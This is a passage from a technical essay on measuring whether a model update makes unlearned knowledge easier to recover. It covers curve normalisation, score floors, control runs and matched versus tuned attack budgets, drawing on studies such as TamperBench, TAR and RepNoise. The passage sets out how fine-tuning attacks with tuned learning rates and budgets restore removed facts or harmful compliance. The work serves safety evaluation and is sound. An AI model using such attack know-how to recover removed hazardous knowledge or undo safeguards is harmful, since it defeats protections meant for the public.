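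If relearning returned every model to exactly 0.908, the gradient-ascent curve would climb almost twice as far as DareU's, although both models would then reveal the same amount. Lu and colleagues conclude from the curves that DareU resists relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO and the "I don't know" model. They may be right, but the normalised plot exaggerates the difference. DareU did worse than the retrained model, and that comparison is more reliable because the two started only 0.026 apart.

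Setting both curves to start at zero can also make them cross when the actual accuracy curves never do. In the six-checkpoint example, the gains are 0, 2, 7, 14, 21 and 25 points for A and 0, 7, 15, 20, 22 and 23 for B. A's gain overtakes B's at about step 133, yet B has the higher accuracy throughout the attack.

Tang and Khanna try to correct for unequal room by dividing the gain by it:

y(t) = (p(t) − p(0)) / (p_original − p(0))

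where p is the probability the model gives to the forgotten answers. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means a full return to the original model. The same correction in the worked example turns A's gain into 25/43, or 58.1 percent of its available room, and B's into 23/39, or 59.0 percent. B looked slightly safer by plain gain and now looks slightly worse, although the data are the same. The correction also becomes unstable when unlearning has mostly failed, because the starting score is then close to the original and the formula divides by almost nothing.

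*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* calls gains hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies, and treats held-out accuracy after the attack as the measure of recovered knowledge. That seems right for a paired comparison. If the update made some removed knowledge visible again, B's higher starting accuracy is part of the harm, and subtracting it would credit the developer for knowledge that an attacker gets without any effort. Gain is still useful for diagnosis, since it separates what the attack added from what the update had already brought back.

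The exception is when B starts higher only because the marking program handles its answering style better. In that case, the tester should fix the marking and rescore both versions before calculating anything.

### Crossing curves and the scale of the step axis

Real curves can cross too, particularly if the successor has a protection that slows only the start of an attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduces TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks. When they trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply during the first few attack steps and then fell quickly, so later steps worked almost normally. That version would have done well in a ten-step test. They then changed the objective to make the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible,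 which eventually held the simulated attacker back at every step.

Suppose A has the same scores as before, but a different successor scores 26, 26, 27, 35, 55 and 62 percent at the six checkpoints. The curves cross at about step 73. The successor's mean accuracy is lower than A's over the first 100 steps (36.8 percent against 39.2) but higher over all 200 (47.7 against 44.6). It takes longer than A to reach 40 percent but less time to reach 47.5. No summary can settle which version is safer until someone decides which attack lengths matter. The clearest way to report this is to give the crossing point and say that the successor resists short attacks better than A but long ones worse.

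*Distance Is Not Enough* reports extraction strength and general ability side by side for several attack lengths, instead of a single score, so readers can see whether the ranking of the methods changes. With the strongest attack data, the model unlearned with the paper's own method always recovered the least of the unlearned models, but the ranking was less stable under weaker attacks.

The scale of the step axis also affects the mean accuracy. On a linear axis, half of the worked example's mean comes from steps 100 to 200, when little changes. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of the number of steps takes up the same width, so the early steps count for more. A linear axis suits someone concerned about the total amount of training an attacker can run, and a logarithmic one suits someone who cares whether recovery takes ten steps or a hundred.

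Tang and Khanna's score is effectively on a logarithmic axis, because their checkpoints mostly double and they weight every interval between checkpoints equally. By this measure, their addition lowered the mean recovery of one unlearning method from about 0.33 to 0.23, and the score fell in all three seeds.

Weighting all checkpoints equally makes the result depend on where the tester puts them. In the worked example, it gives a mean accuracy of 38.3 percent for A and 46.1 percent for B. If the tester adds checkpoints at steps 125, 150 and 175, exactly on the existing lines, the means rise to 42.7 and 48.9 percent, although neither curve has changed. Averaging over a true logarithmic axis avoids this problem but can't include step 0, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Replacing log(t) with log(1 + t), where t is the step number, allows step 0 to be included.

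Linear means depend on the length of the attack. If both curves stayed flat after step 200 and the tester continued to step 1,000, the gap between the means for A and B would shrink from 6.1 points to 2.8. The two versions would look more alike only because the test included more steps in which nothing changed.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose an area of a different kind. At each of K relearning steps, they take the model's current error and subtract the error it would have after training had fully converged. The sum of these differences is the convergence delay:

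delay = Σ from t = 0 to K of [error(t) − error at convergence]

A large delay means slow relearning. Their theory shows that a modest K is enough to approximate an endless attack, but it assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the same optimum from any starting point. This is reasonable when the attack trains and tests on the same forgotten data, because almost any model can eventually learn those examples. It is less reasonable with held-out questions, where A and B may plateau at different levels. Using each version's own final error instead would be worse, because a version that stayed at 27 percent for the whole attack would have a delay of zero, the same as one that recovered everything immediately.

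### Free-text scores and their floor

On multiple-choice questions, a model without the knowledge has a known expected score, provided it always picks an option. On free-text questions, it would score nearly zero if graded on exact names, but it can score higher under ROUGE-L, which gives credit for familiar phrasing and for words that the answer shares with the question.

The floor can be high. Lu and colleagues' retrained Llama-2-7B scored 0.381 on the TOFU questions without ever having seen the answers. When asked which book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan most clearly shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist, it repeated most of the question in a fluent sentence and made up the title "The X-Ray of Shadows". The floor also varies with the material, and was only 0.172 when the task was to continue abstracts of scientific papers.

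The relearning curves can therefore rise without the models recovering any facts. The gradient-ascent model started at 0.000 because it no longer produced sensible sentences, so it could gain 0.38 just by learning to write normally again. The "I don't know" model could gain 0.35 by starting to attempt answers.

A threshold set without regard to the floor has the same fault. Half of the original model's score of 0.908 is 0.454, only 0.073 above the 0.381 scored by a model that never knew the answers. The midpoint between the floor and the original score is (0.381 + 0.908) / 2 ≈ 0.64, and a model would be much less likely to reach that through fluent guessing.

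Retraining a large model to find the floor is rarely possible. The tester could instead ask an unrelated model of similar size about private or invented facts that it can't have seen, though a different writing style might shift the score a little. For facts with short answers, it is simpler to check whether the correct name or date appears in the response. "The X-Ray of Shadows" and a page of gibberish would then both score zero.

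## Telling returned knowledge from a changed ability to learn

When the updated model B relearns faster than the unlearned model A, the update may have made the removed knowledge easier to recover, or B may learn everything faster. The relearning curves alone can't separate the two, because the attack takes d / r steps, where d is the lead of the wrong answer and r is the progress per step, so a smaller d and a larger r both shorten it. Misreading slower relearning is more dangerous, because a B that learns everything more slowly can look better protected than A while holding exactly the same knowledge.

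Three control runs help to narrow down the explanation:

| Control | What the tester trains | Explanation it can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | The model before unlearning, on the attack set | Scores are low because the attack is weak or spoils the model's answers |
| Retain-only reference | A model trained without the removed data, on the attack set | The attack taught the answers or made them easy to guess |
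| New facts | Copies of A and B, on invented facts | One version learns everything faster |

### The original model and the recovery rate

Deeb and Roger attack the original model as well as the unlearned one, and report

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the attacked unlearned model / accuracy on V of the attacked original model

where V is the held-out part of the removed facts. Training on hundreds of multiple-choice questions can change any model's score on V, for instance by making it better at the format or by overwriting some of what it knew. Because both models go through the same training, the ratio largely cancels such effects.

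For a paired comparison, the tester computes one recovery rate per version. Suppose that, after the attack, the original answers 72 percent of V correctly, A 44 percent and B 58 percent. Dividing by the original's score gives recovery rates of 44/72 = 61 percent for A and 58/72 = 81 percent for B. The comparison with the original shows that B is only 14 points short of a model that never went through unlearning, but dividing both scores by the same number can't change their order or explain the gap between A and B.

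The rate never falls to zero on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options would still get 25/72 = 35 percent. Deeb and Roger found rates below 35 percent for two methods on the corrected birthday data, and these rates may therefore mean almost no recovery.

They also used this control on a model protected by RepNoise, which makes fine-tuning on harmful text harder by adding noise to the model's internal response to that text. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, the attack raised the protected model's accuracy to the level that the same training produced in the original model. They needed the original model's score to know that there was little accuracy left to recover.

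The original can't show how the update affected learning in general, because it hasn't been through the update. A developer could apply the same update to the original and attack the result, much as Li, Wang and colleagues put an unprotected model through their economics training. If this updated original scored only 60 percent, B's rate would be 58/60 = 97 percent. The update would then have reduced what the attack can recover from any model, and the attack would be recovering nearly all of that from B. This control is only approximate, since the same update data can change two different starting models in different ways.

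### A reference that never had the knowledge

A reference model trained only on the retain set shows how high the attack can push the score when there is nothing to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues used retrained image classifiers for this purpose.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) shows the same logic in speech models. It describes "adoptee" models that learned one language, switched to another, and later relearned the first. When relearning German, an adoptee model that had started with it reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than comparison models with no early German. Switching languages once might make a model better at learning any language, so the paper also includes a model that had switched from a third language. The adoptee still needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than that model, so most of the advantage evidently came from the early German.

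Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, recommend a retain-only control for models that handle images as well as text. The tester retrains the unlearned model and the control on the same budget, meaning the same number of examples and steps, learning rate and trainable weights. Repeating this at several budgets shows how each model's recovery depends on the budget. If the unlearned model consistently recovers faster than the control, it probably still held some of the information. Chen and colleagues don't consider final accuracy after unlimited retraining sufficient evidence of this, because a model that never knew the facts could reach the same accuracy.

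The published results include only one relearning score per model, not the comparison at each budget. The score averages the errors on two kinds of question with a measure of how little the written answers overlap with the true ones, so a high score means the model relearned little of the removed knowledge.

| Model | Relearning score | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on the facts, never unlearned | 0.759 | 0.421 |
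| Retain-only reference | 0.760 | 0.444 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.997 | 0.066 |
| SMFA (forgetting through an adapter) | 0.806 | 0.148 |
| RMU | 0.800 | 0.428 |
| MANU (forgetting by pruning neurons) | 0.666 | 0.439 |

Gradient ascent and SMFA have the two highest relearning scores of the ten methods, and each left a model that scored zero on six of seven general benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that gradient ascent's robustness may partly reflect a broad loss of the ability to answer.

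The top two rows show a bigger problem. A model that had been taught the facts and a model that never saw them got practically the same score, so the test could hardly detect knowledge of those facts. The fine-tuned model had probably not learned much to begin with, since before any attack it completed 13.5 percent of the blanks in the forget set correctly, compared with 12.5 percent for the reference. A tester should check that the original and the reference differ clearly before using either for comparison.

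The same paper also gives a formula that a paired comparison could borrow:

R = min(change in the retain-only reference / change in the unlearned model, 1)

Both models train on the same forget-set examples, and "change" means how much of the apparent forgetting is reversed. A value of 0.5 means that the unlearned model regained twice as much as the reference learned. Chen and colleagues use R to grade measures of unlearning, and they prefer measures on which the two models relearn alike. A measure that detects nothing can therefore score well. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy gets 0.978, although it barely separates models trained on the target facts from models trained without them. If A and B are compared using one good measure, a lower R for B would suggest that more knowledge survived in B than in A.

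With both an original and a reference, the tester can place each version between them:

share recovered = (score − reference score) / (original score − reference score)

If the reference reaches 30 percent after the attack in the earlier example, the share is (44 − 30)/(72 − 30) = 33 percent for A and (58 − 30)/(72 − 30) = 67 percent for B. The two versions are much further apart on this measure than on recovery rate, which was 61 percent for A and 81 percent for B.

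### Teaching both versions new facts

To measure learning speed directly, the tester can teach both versions facts that were in neither one's training data, such as the birthdays of invented people. The tester should write these facts after B is finished, so the update data can't contain them. The tester then trains fresh copies of A and B on the facts, with the same settings, number of examples and scoring steps as in the attack.

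In the new-facts run, the test questions have to cover the same facts the model was just taught, in different words, because no model can work out a random birthday it was never told. A relearning attack trains on some removed facts and tests others. The new-facts run therefore measures how fast a version learns what it reads, while the attack measures how much training on some facts improves its answers about others. An update could affect one more than the other.

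The new facts should also match the removed ones in length and difficulty, but not in sentence pattern. If they share the stock opening that unlearning suppressed in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, A may learn the facts but fail the questions because it avoids the opening. A successor whose update restored the opening would then look like a faster learner, and using the control to correct for that difference would hide some of the removed knowledge that had come back.

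Familiarity with a name might also speed up learning. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tests this by comparing three groups of associations, each linking a name to an answer. A model had previously learned the right answers in one group and wrong but plausible answers in another. The control group had equal exposure but no learned answer. The model relearned the learned associations faster than the controls in all three seeds, by an average of 0.177 nats, a unit for differences in log-probability.

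If practice with the names and the type of question were enough, the group with wrong answers should also have beaten the controls, but on average it did not (a difference of −0.002 nats). However, the estimates of how many updates the earlier training saved are very uncertain, and for two of the three seeds they are consistent with an effect in either direction. In a paired comparison, the tester could guard against a practice effect by including new facts both about people mentioned in the update data and about people who aren't.

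### Similar recovery, different learning

*Not All Change Is Damage*, by Li, Tao and colleagues, has the clearest evidence that similar recovery can hide a large difference in learning. Their method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), adds a defence to a model that has already been through unlearning:

1. Copy the defended model and train a temporary adapter on the copy for 20 steps so that it relearns removed answers. Record the weight change Δ after 5, 10 and 20 steps.
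2. Add each recorded change to the defended model and to a frozen copy of the undefended unlearned model, which serves as a reference.
3. Adjust the defence, which is a second adapter, so that the changed defended model still fails on removed facts but matches the changed reference on retained data.
4. Repeat for 100 rounds. Fine-tune each of the last five saved versions on news classification for 10 steps, and release the one that learns best.

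The reference in step 3 has to receive the update as well. Suppose the defence instead had to match the reference as it was before the update. Let q₀ be the reference's predictions on retained data before the update, q_Δ its predictions afterwards, and p the predictions of the defended model with the update added. The gradients of the two possible losses are related by

∇L_before = ∇L_matched + ∇E[⟨q_Δ − q₀, log p⟩]

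where E averages over the words of the retained answers. The extra term depends on what the update changed, and minimising it pushes p back towards q₀. The defence would learn to undo ordinary learning along with the recovery of removed facts.

Li, Tao and colleagues switched the two main parts of their method on and off, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 40 TOFU questions removed with gradient difference. The attack trained the model on a tenth of the removed examples. Recovery is 100 times the highest ROUGE-L recall on the remaining removed examples across several attack settings. The last column shows accuracy after a separate fine-tuning run on news classification.

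| Defence | Reference gets the update | Selection by learning | Recovery | News accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 45.41 | 82.03 |
| Partial | No | No | 25.58 | 76.17 |
| Partial | No | Yes | 23.89 | 78.91 |
| Partial | Yes | No | 24.52 | 82.42 |
| Full UMU | Yes | Yes | 24.98 | 85.16 |

Two of the defences select for learning and differ only in whether the reference gets the update. Their recovery is 23.89 and 24.98, a gap that means little with at most 36 questions left for scoring. Their news accuracy is 78.91 and 85.16, a gap of 6.25 points. Someone who ranked the defences by recovery alone would choose the one that learns worse than the undefended model. Full UMU learned better than the undefended model and still recovered far less, so slow learning on this task can't explain its low recovery.

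Giving the retained-data loss the lowest weight tested raised the news accuracy of the version with the unchanged reference to 81.44, but also raised its recovery to 44.12. At the highest weight, recovery fell to 9.74 for that version and 11.32 for UMU, with news accuracy of 74.36 and 84.62 respectively. These two recovery scores are suspiciously low, because both models scored about 18 before the attack and randomly mismatched answers score 19.71 on this benchmark. The attack probably made the answers shorter or less coherent, so the drop is not good evidence of stronger removal.

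Final scores don't show whether a model learned quickly and then recovered the removed facts or learned too slowly to recover anything. Li, Tao and colleagues therefore tracked both news accuracy and recovery of the removed facts through a single 891-step news-classification run. All three models began with about 61 percent news accuracy. UMU trailed the undefended model at step 20 but had passed it by step 50.

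| Model | Final news accuracy | Removed-fact score, start to end | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 82.03 | 19.32 to 22.18 | 2.86 |
| Reference does not get the update | 78.91 | 18.61 to 18.93 | 0.32 |
| Full UMU | 85.16 | 18.45 to 19.33 | 0.88 |

The model that learned least has the flattest recovery curve. But all the rises are small, and the scores stay close to the 19.71 for mismatched answers. The run is much better evidence about learning than about how well each model would withstand an attack.

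The paper gives two figures for the average reduction in recovery under deliberate attack, 30.4 points in the abstract and 28.8 in the introduction. The 28.8 figure averages attacks that train on 10% of the forget set, while the 30.4 figure also includes attacks that train on 30%. Both cover twelve settings, which combine two benchmarks, two models and three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and KLUE, which changes only the neurons most closely tied to the target knowledge). The abstract mentions four methods, but its average leaves out NPO, which already resisted relearning well and so had little room to improve. Including NPO lowers the 30.4 to about 23.5.

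The reported 3.5-point gain in new-task accuracy was measured only on news classification, which was also used in selecting the released model. The gain doesn't seem to be an artefact of that selection, since gains in the same twelve settings average 2.4 points for judging sentiment, 3.6 for matching paraphrases and 3.3 for school mathematics.

### Subtracting the change in learning

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway. Applied here, it subtracts the change in learning new facts from the change in recovery:

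D = (R_B − R_A) − (N_B − N_A)

R is accuracy on the evaluation set after the attack, and N is accuracy on the new facts after the same number of steps. A positive D suggests that the update brought removed knowledge within easier reach. Some invented scores, in percent:

| Successor | Removed facts, A and B | New facts, A and B | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge within easier reach | 40 and 55 | 60 and 60 | +15 |
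| Learns everything faster | 40 and 55 | 60 and 75 | 0 |
| Knowledge within easier reach, but learns more slowly | 40 and 40 | 60 and 45 | +15 |

In the last row, A and B recover equally well, so a tester who skipped the new-facts run would see no problem. A later update that restored B's learning speed could expose the knowledge.

*Lost but not erased* uses similar reasoning when it swaps layers between models to find where the lost language is stored. Swapping layers may itself disrupt learning, so it compares only models that have undergone the same operation, which cancels the shared disruption.

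The formula works only if a change in learning speed moves scores on removed and new facts by the same number of points. This can fail even when only speed has changed. Suppose A reaches 30 percent on removed facts after 10 steps and 45 percent after 20, while on new facts it reaches 50 and then 90 percent. B is identical except that it learns twice as fast, so after 10 steps it reaches 45 percent on removed facts and 90 percent on new ones. D is then (45 − 30) − (90 − 50) = −25, which wrongly implies that the update made the removed knowledge harder to recover.

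Steps to recovery handle this case better. If T is the number of steps to a fixed threshold, d / r gives

T_A / T_B = (d_A / d_B) · (r_B / r_A) for removed facts

T_A / T_B = r_B / r_A for new facts, which are equally unfamiliar to both versions

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes the learning speed and leaves d_A / d_B. If A needs 60 steps and B 20 to recover the removed facts, B is three times as fast. If A needs 90 steps and B 45 to learn the new facts, B learns twice as fast in general. The remaining factor of 1.5 is the part that a general change in speed doesn't explain. (Both versions have to reach the thresholds, so this won't work for a version that never recovers.)

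Neither calculation works if the update changes learning more in some subjects than in others, and learning ability doesn't seem to be a single quantity. In Li, Tao and colleagues' TOFU tests on Llama, the model unlearned with RMU had the lowest news accuracy of the four undefended models, 79.69, but the highest mathematics score, 39.95. Similarly, an update on medical text might help B learn medical facts without helping it learn history.

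It therefore helps to teach two sets of new facts, one from the same field as the removed knowledge and one from an unrelated field. If D has the same sign for both sets, an uneven change in learning is a less likely explanation. If B learns slowly only in the removed field, the developer may have trained it to resist learning that subject, and B could still contain the removed facts despite this resistance.

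If B recovers dangerous facts in 20 steps because it learns everything faster, the attacker still benefits, so the risk has increased even if D is zero. B should therefore be judged by the uncorrected comparison, and the developer should use D to help decide what to fix.

### When no retain-only reference exists

For most large models, a retain-only reference is out of reach, but several substitutes cover part of what it would show.

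When the facts are invented, the model from before it was taught them already serves as a reference. Deeb and Roger checked their birthday data this way. However, results on facts learned in fine-tuning may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

For recent events, an older model whose training data ended before they happened can be used instead. If training on the attack set raises the older model's score on the evaluation questions well above chance, the set itself supplies answers. A developer could also train two small models, one with and one without the documents known to cover the removed subject, and run the attack on both. Neither substitute learns exactly like A or B, so a low score is only moderate evidence that the attack set doesn't supply answers.

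Decoy questions take less work. The tester writes questions about invented subjects in the same form as the evaluation set and picks the "correct" options at random. Any rise in A's or B's score on the decoys during the attack must come from answer format, marking or chance. Decoys don't show whether the attack set helps a model infer real answers, so a person still has to look for facts that imply one another.

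If none of these is possible, A remains the baseline. A leak in the attack set affects both versions, but the faster learner may benefit more from it, so the new-facts run is essential. The tester can then report whether the attack extracts more from B than from A, and whether B also learns new facts faster. The tester still won't know how much of either score comes from knowledge that survived the original unlearning.

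## Whether a matched attack budget is fair

The paired comparison uses the same attack settings on both versions, but a real attacker trying to recover the removed knowledge from version B can raise the learning rate, train for longer and keep whichever run works best. Version B might therefore resist the tester's settings but fail against slightly different ones.

Let h stand for all the settings of an attack, such as its learning rate, length and adapter size, and let R(A, h) be the accuracy that the attack recovers from A with those settings. There are two ways to compare the versions:

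matched difference = R(B, h) − R(A, h), for one fixed h

tuned difference = max over h of R(B, h) − max over h of R(A, h)

A developer can use the matched difference to see whether the update changed the model's response to a known attack, and the tuned difference to see whether relearning is now easier for a capable attacker who picks the best settings for each version separately.

The two can disagree. Take a hypothetical successor C, and attack it and A for 100 steps at two learning rates:

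| Learning rate | Recovered from A | Recovered from C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 48% | 36% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44% | 53% |
| Better of the two | 48% | 53% |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack recovers 12 points less from C than from A, so C easily passes the matched test. But at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack recovers 53 percent from C, which is more than it recovers from A at either rate and makes C 5 points worse by the tuned standard.

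This kind of error has a predictable direction. Let h_A be the setting that recovers most from A, and h_B the one that recovers most from B. At h_A, A is already at its maximum, while B may be below its own. At h_B it is the other way round. So

R(B, h_A) − R(A, h_A) ≤ tuned difference ≤ R(B, h_B) − R(A, h_B)

For C, the three numbers are −12, 5 and 9. A developer who tuned an attack on A and reuses it on every successor therefore has a test that can only flatter the successor. If B fails this test, it would fail the tuned test too. If B passes, the tuned difference could still be much larger. (The inequality holds for true accuracies. With measured ones, noise can upset it by a few points.)

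### Why the best settings move

A toy example shows how an update can change the best learning rate. Suppose the attack has to move a single weight to a target, and the loss is quadratic with curvature k. Each step with learning rate η then multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηk. If k is 1 for A and 0.2 for C, a learning rate of 1 takes A to the target in one step but closes only a fifth of C's remaining distance per step. A learning rate of 5 takes C to the target in one step, but A overshoots to four times its original distance and moves further away with every step. In real attacks, AdamW rescales the steps, which offsets part of this effect.

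Further training seems to change how strongly a model reacts to a fixed learning rate. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, in a model with 30 million weights, fine-tuning at a fixed rate changed perplexity more the longer the model had been pretrained. If that carries over, A's old recipe could change a heavily retrained B more than it changed A, perhaps enough to break it. Most updates are tiny compared with pretraining, so this effect may often be small.

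The range of useful learning rates isn't wide. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), accuracy on the WMDP biology questions barely changed during a relearning attack at 10⁻⁶, whereas the paper's main attacks used 10⁻⁵. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, learning rates that were too high destroyed the model. The range also depends on the attack data. In *Erase or Hide?*, training on harmful data was most effective between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and training on benign data between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. A tester who replaces leaked attack examples with a different kind of text may need to retune the attack.

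Published data contain a reversal rather like C's, although for harmful answers instead of removed facts. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and several defended copies on harmful questions with compliant answers. They used three learning rates, each with 1,000 and with 10,000 examples. A classifier then scored how harmful the answers were:

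| Model | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | Highest of all six settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The adversarial-loss defence trains a model to do badly on harmful answers and well on harmless ones. It looks useful at the lowest learning rate, where it does 0.21 better than no defence. At the highest learning rate that advantage disappears, and the defence does 0.03 worse than none, though that difference could easily be noise.

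RepNoise, the paper's own method, held up at all six settings. Six settings are a small sample of what an attacker could try, though. Tamirisa and colleagues tested a RepNoise model with five fine-tuning attacks of their own, after which jailbreaks worked on it 74.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for an ordinary model trained to refuse. (The two started from different generations of Llama, so the small gap between them means little.)

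### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench around tuned budgets. They attacked 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the model on harmful material, two fine-tuned it on harmless text from books, and one altered the model's internal signals without changing its weights.

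For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Optuna chose the learning rate (from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³), the number of training steps (six options from 16 to 1,024), the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format and, for adapter attacks, the adapter's rank. With 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks, this came to 6,720 runs. The researchers tried only one setting for the ninth attack, because each of its runs took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

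From each set of 40 trials, they kept the one with the highest harmfulness score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 percent of its original value. A model that starts at 45 percent could therefore fall to 40.5 percent. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the model complies with harmful requests in specific and convincing detail. All 21 models, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under their worst attack.

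The benchmark includes base models and their post-trained versions. These pairs resemble a version A and its successor, because developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models were generally less harmful after an attack than their base versions. Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models usually ended up more harmful than their base versions, most clearly at one billion weights and only slightly at three and eight billion.

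Hossain and colleagues traced the difference to the models' answers. The attacked Qwen3-4B refused a little more often than its base version and gave vaguer answers when it complied. The two attacked 8-billion-weight Llama models refused equally often, but the instruction-tuned one wrote slightly better harmful answers. The same broad kind of update can therefore change the result in either direction, so a developer can't assume that a result from one model family will hold for another.

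TamperBench measures refusal, not unlearning. Nobody had removed the relevant knowledge from these models, so the scores don't measure how quickly removed facts would return. But the toolkit includes WMDP, and a tester could adapt the toolkit's search to relearning attacks.

A smaller experiment in the paper shows how much the budget's size matters, even when the attacker tunes within it. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster against it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut harmfulness after this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. No defence in the experiment kept harmfulness below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. They also cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

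Some studies report an average over many attacks instead of a maximum. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 attacks on their TAR models, by default for 500 steps each, and found an average accuracy of 35.2 percent on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 70.5 percent for the undefended model. But protection was weaker against some adapter attacks and at some learning rates not used in TAR's training. If 25 attacks each leave a model at 28 percent accuracy and one raises it to 70 percent, the average is below 30 percent, but an attacker would use the one that works.

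### Units of budget

An equal budget also needs a unit, such as steps, examples, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) or computation. If B has the same size and tokenizer as A, an equal number of steps means equal examples, equal tokens and nearly equal computation. If B is larger, the same number of steps takes more computation, and if B has a different tokenizer, the same examples can contain a different number of tokens.

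Suppose A has 7 billion weights and B has 14 billion. The attack on A runs for 64 steps with 8 examples per step. Each example is 100 tokens long for A and 80 for B. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The attack on A processes 51,200 tokens and needs about 2.15 × 10¹⁵ operations. Each step on B uses four fifths as many tokens but twice as many weights, so it costs 1.6 times as much. This leaves three versions of "the same budget" for B:

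| Held equal | Steps for B | Invented recovery from B | Compared with A at 46% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | 40 | 41% | 5 points lower |
| Steps or examples per run | 64 | 47% | 1 point higher |
| Tokens | 80 | 50% | 4 points higher |

The tester has to choose the unit before seeing these results. The sensible choice is whatever the attacker is likely to run short of, which is rarely computation. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of an Nvidia A100 chip's peak speed, B's 64 steps take roughly 34 seconds. Searching for good settings and scoring the answers would take far longer.

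Examples are often scarcer. When Hossain and colleagues gave one adapter attack 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, its best harmfulness scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Letting the search choose among more optimisers didn't help. The most meaningful limit on a relearning attack is probably the number of distinct removed facts the attacker has to collect, which a new tokenizer doesn't affect.

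The number of search trials measures tuning effort. A trial on a large model counts the same as one on a small model, although it takes more compute. Hossain and colleagues ran only 30 trials per attack on models with 32 and 70 billion weights.

The attack budget can also be matched by wall-clock time. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), which compares unlearning methods, gives each method the same time to try different settings and keeps the best run. This is simple to enforce, but it favours whichever method or model the software runs faster. If B is quantized, it could get more or fewer steps than A just because of how well a library supports its number format.

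A budget in dollars combines the other measures of attack effort and is probably closest to how an attacker thinks. Computing prices change, so when the releases are a year apart, the tester should price the attacks on A and B as of the same date. If A was originally tested with a budget of 100 dollars, its old result may describe an attack that now costs 60.

The attack budget has a natural upper limit. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker would spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, since an attacker with that much to spend could train an unprotected model instead.

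### Arguments for and against matching

Matching takes fewer runs. Five seeds on each of two versions take ten runs, while a search with 40 trials per version takes 80 before any trial is repeated. Matching is also easier for another laboratory to repeat, because a fixed recipe specifies every run, whereas a search that adapts to earlier results can take a different path after a small numerical difference.

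Matching also isolates the effect of the update better. If the attack settings are identical, the difference in results comes from the two models and the randomness of training. If the attack is tuned separately for each model, the difference also depends on how well each search went, so B may look worse than A only because the search on A missed the best settings.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of settings doesn't always matter. Tran and Woo measured relearning at learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and found that the ranking of unlearning methods stayed the same. However, they compared different methods, whose results may differ much more than those of a model and its successor. A poorly chosen learning rate can reverse a small difference without reversing a large one.

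*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* used one fixed budget for its relearning attack, which was enough to separate two groups of models. Those that had barely changed or had collapsed regained at most about 1 percentage point, while five others regained between 6 and 30. But a single budget can't show whether the model that regained 6 points held less knowledge than the one that regained 30, or just needed a different learning rate.

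The main argument against matching, which follows from the inequality above, is that attack settings tuned on the old version usually suit the new one less well, and so bias the comparison in its favour. A developer could exploit this by training the new version until its standard attack stops working, without making the model any safer from other attacks. Changes to attack settings have already overturned published claims of resistance to fine-tuning.

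One response is to tune the recipe on a third model, such as another unlearned model of the same size. This removes the built-in advantage for B, but the recipe may still suit A or B better by chance. Running the matched comparison at three or four learning rates is safer. It would have revealed the problem with successor C, and it takes much less compute than a full search.

Sometimes the attacker can't tune the attack, for example when people can reach B only through a fine-tuning service that fixes the learning rate. The attack that matters is then the one that uses the provider's setting. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* suggests that providers limit the learning rate as an extra defence. With such a limit, the maximum should be taken over the settings the service allows, and if it allows only one, the matched and tuned differences are the same. The result no longer holds if the weights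 leak or the provider relaxes the limit.

A search has its own blind spots. If a fraction p of the possible settings works on a model, n random trials find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

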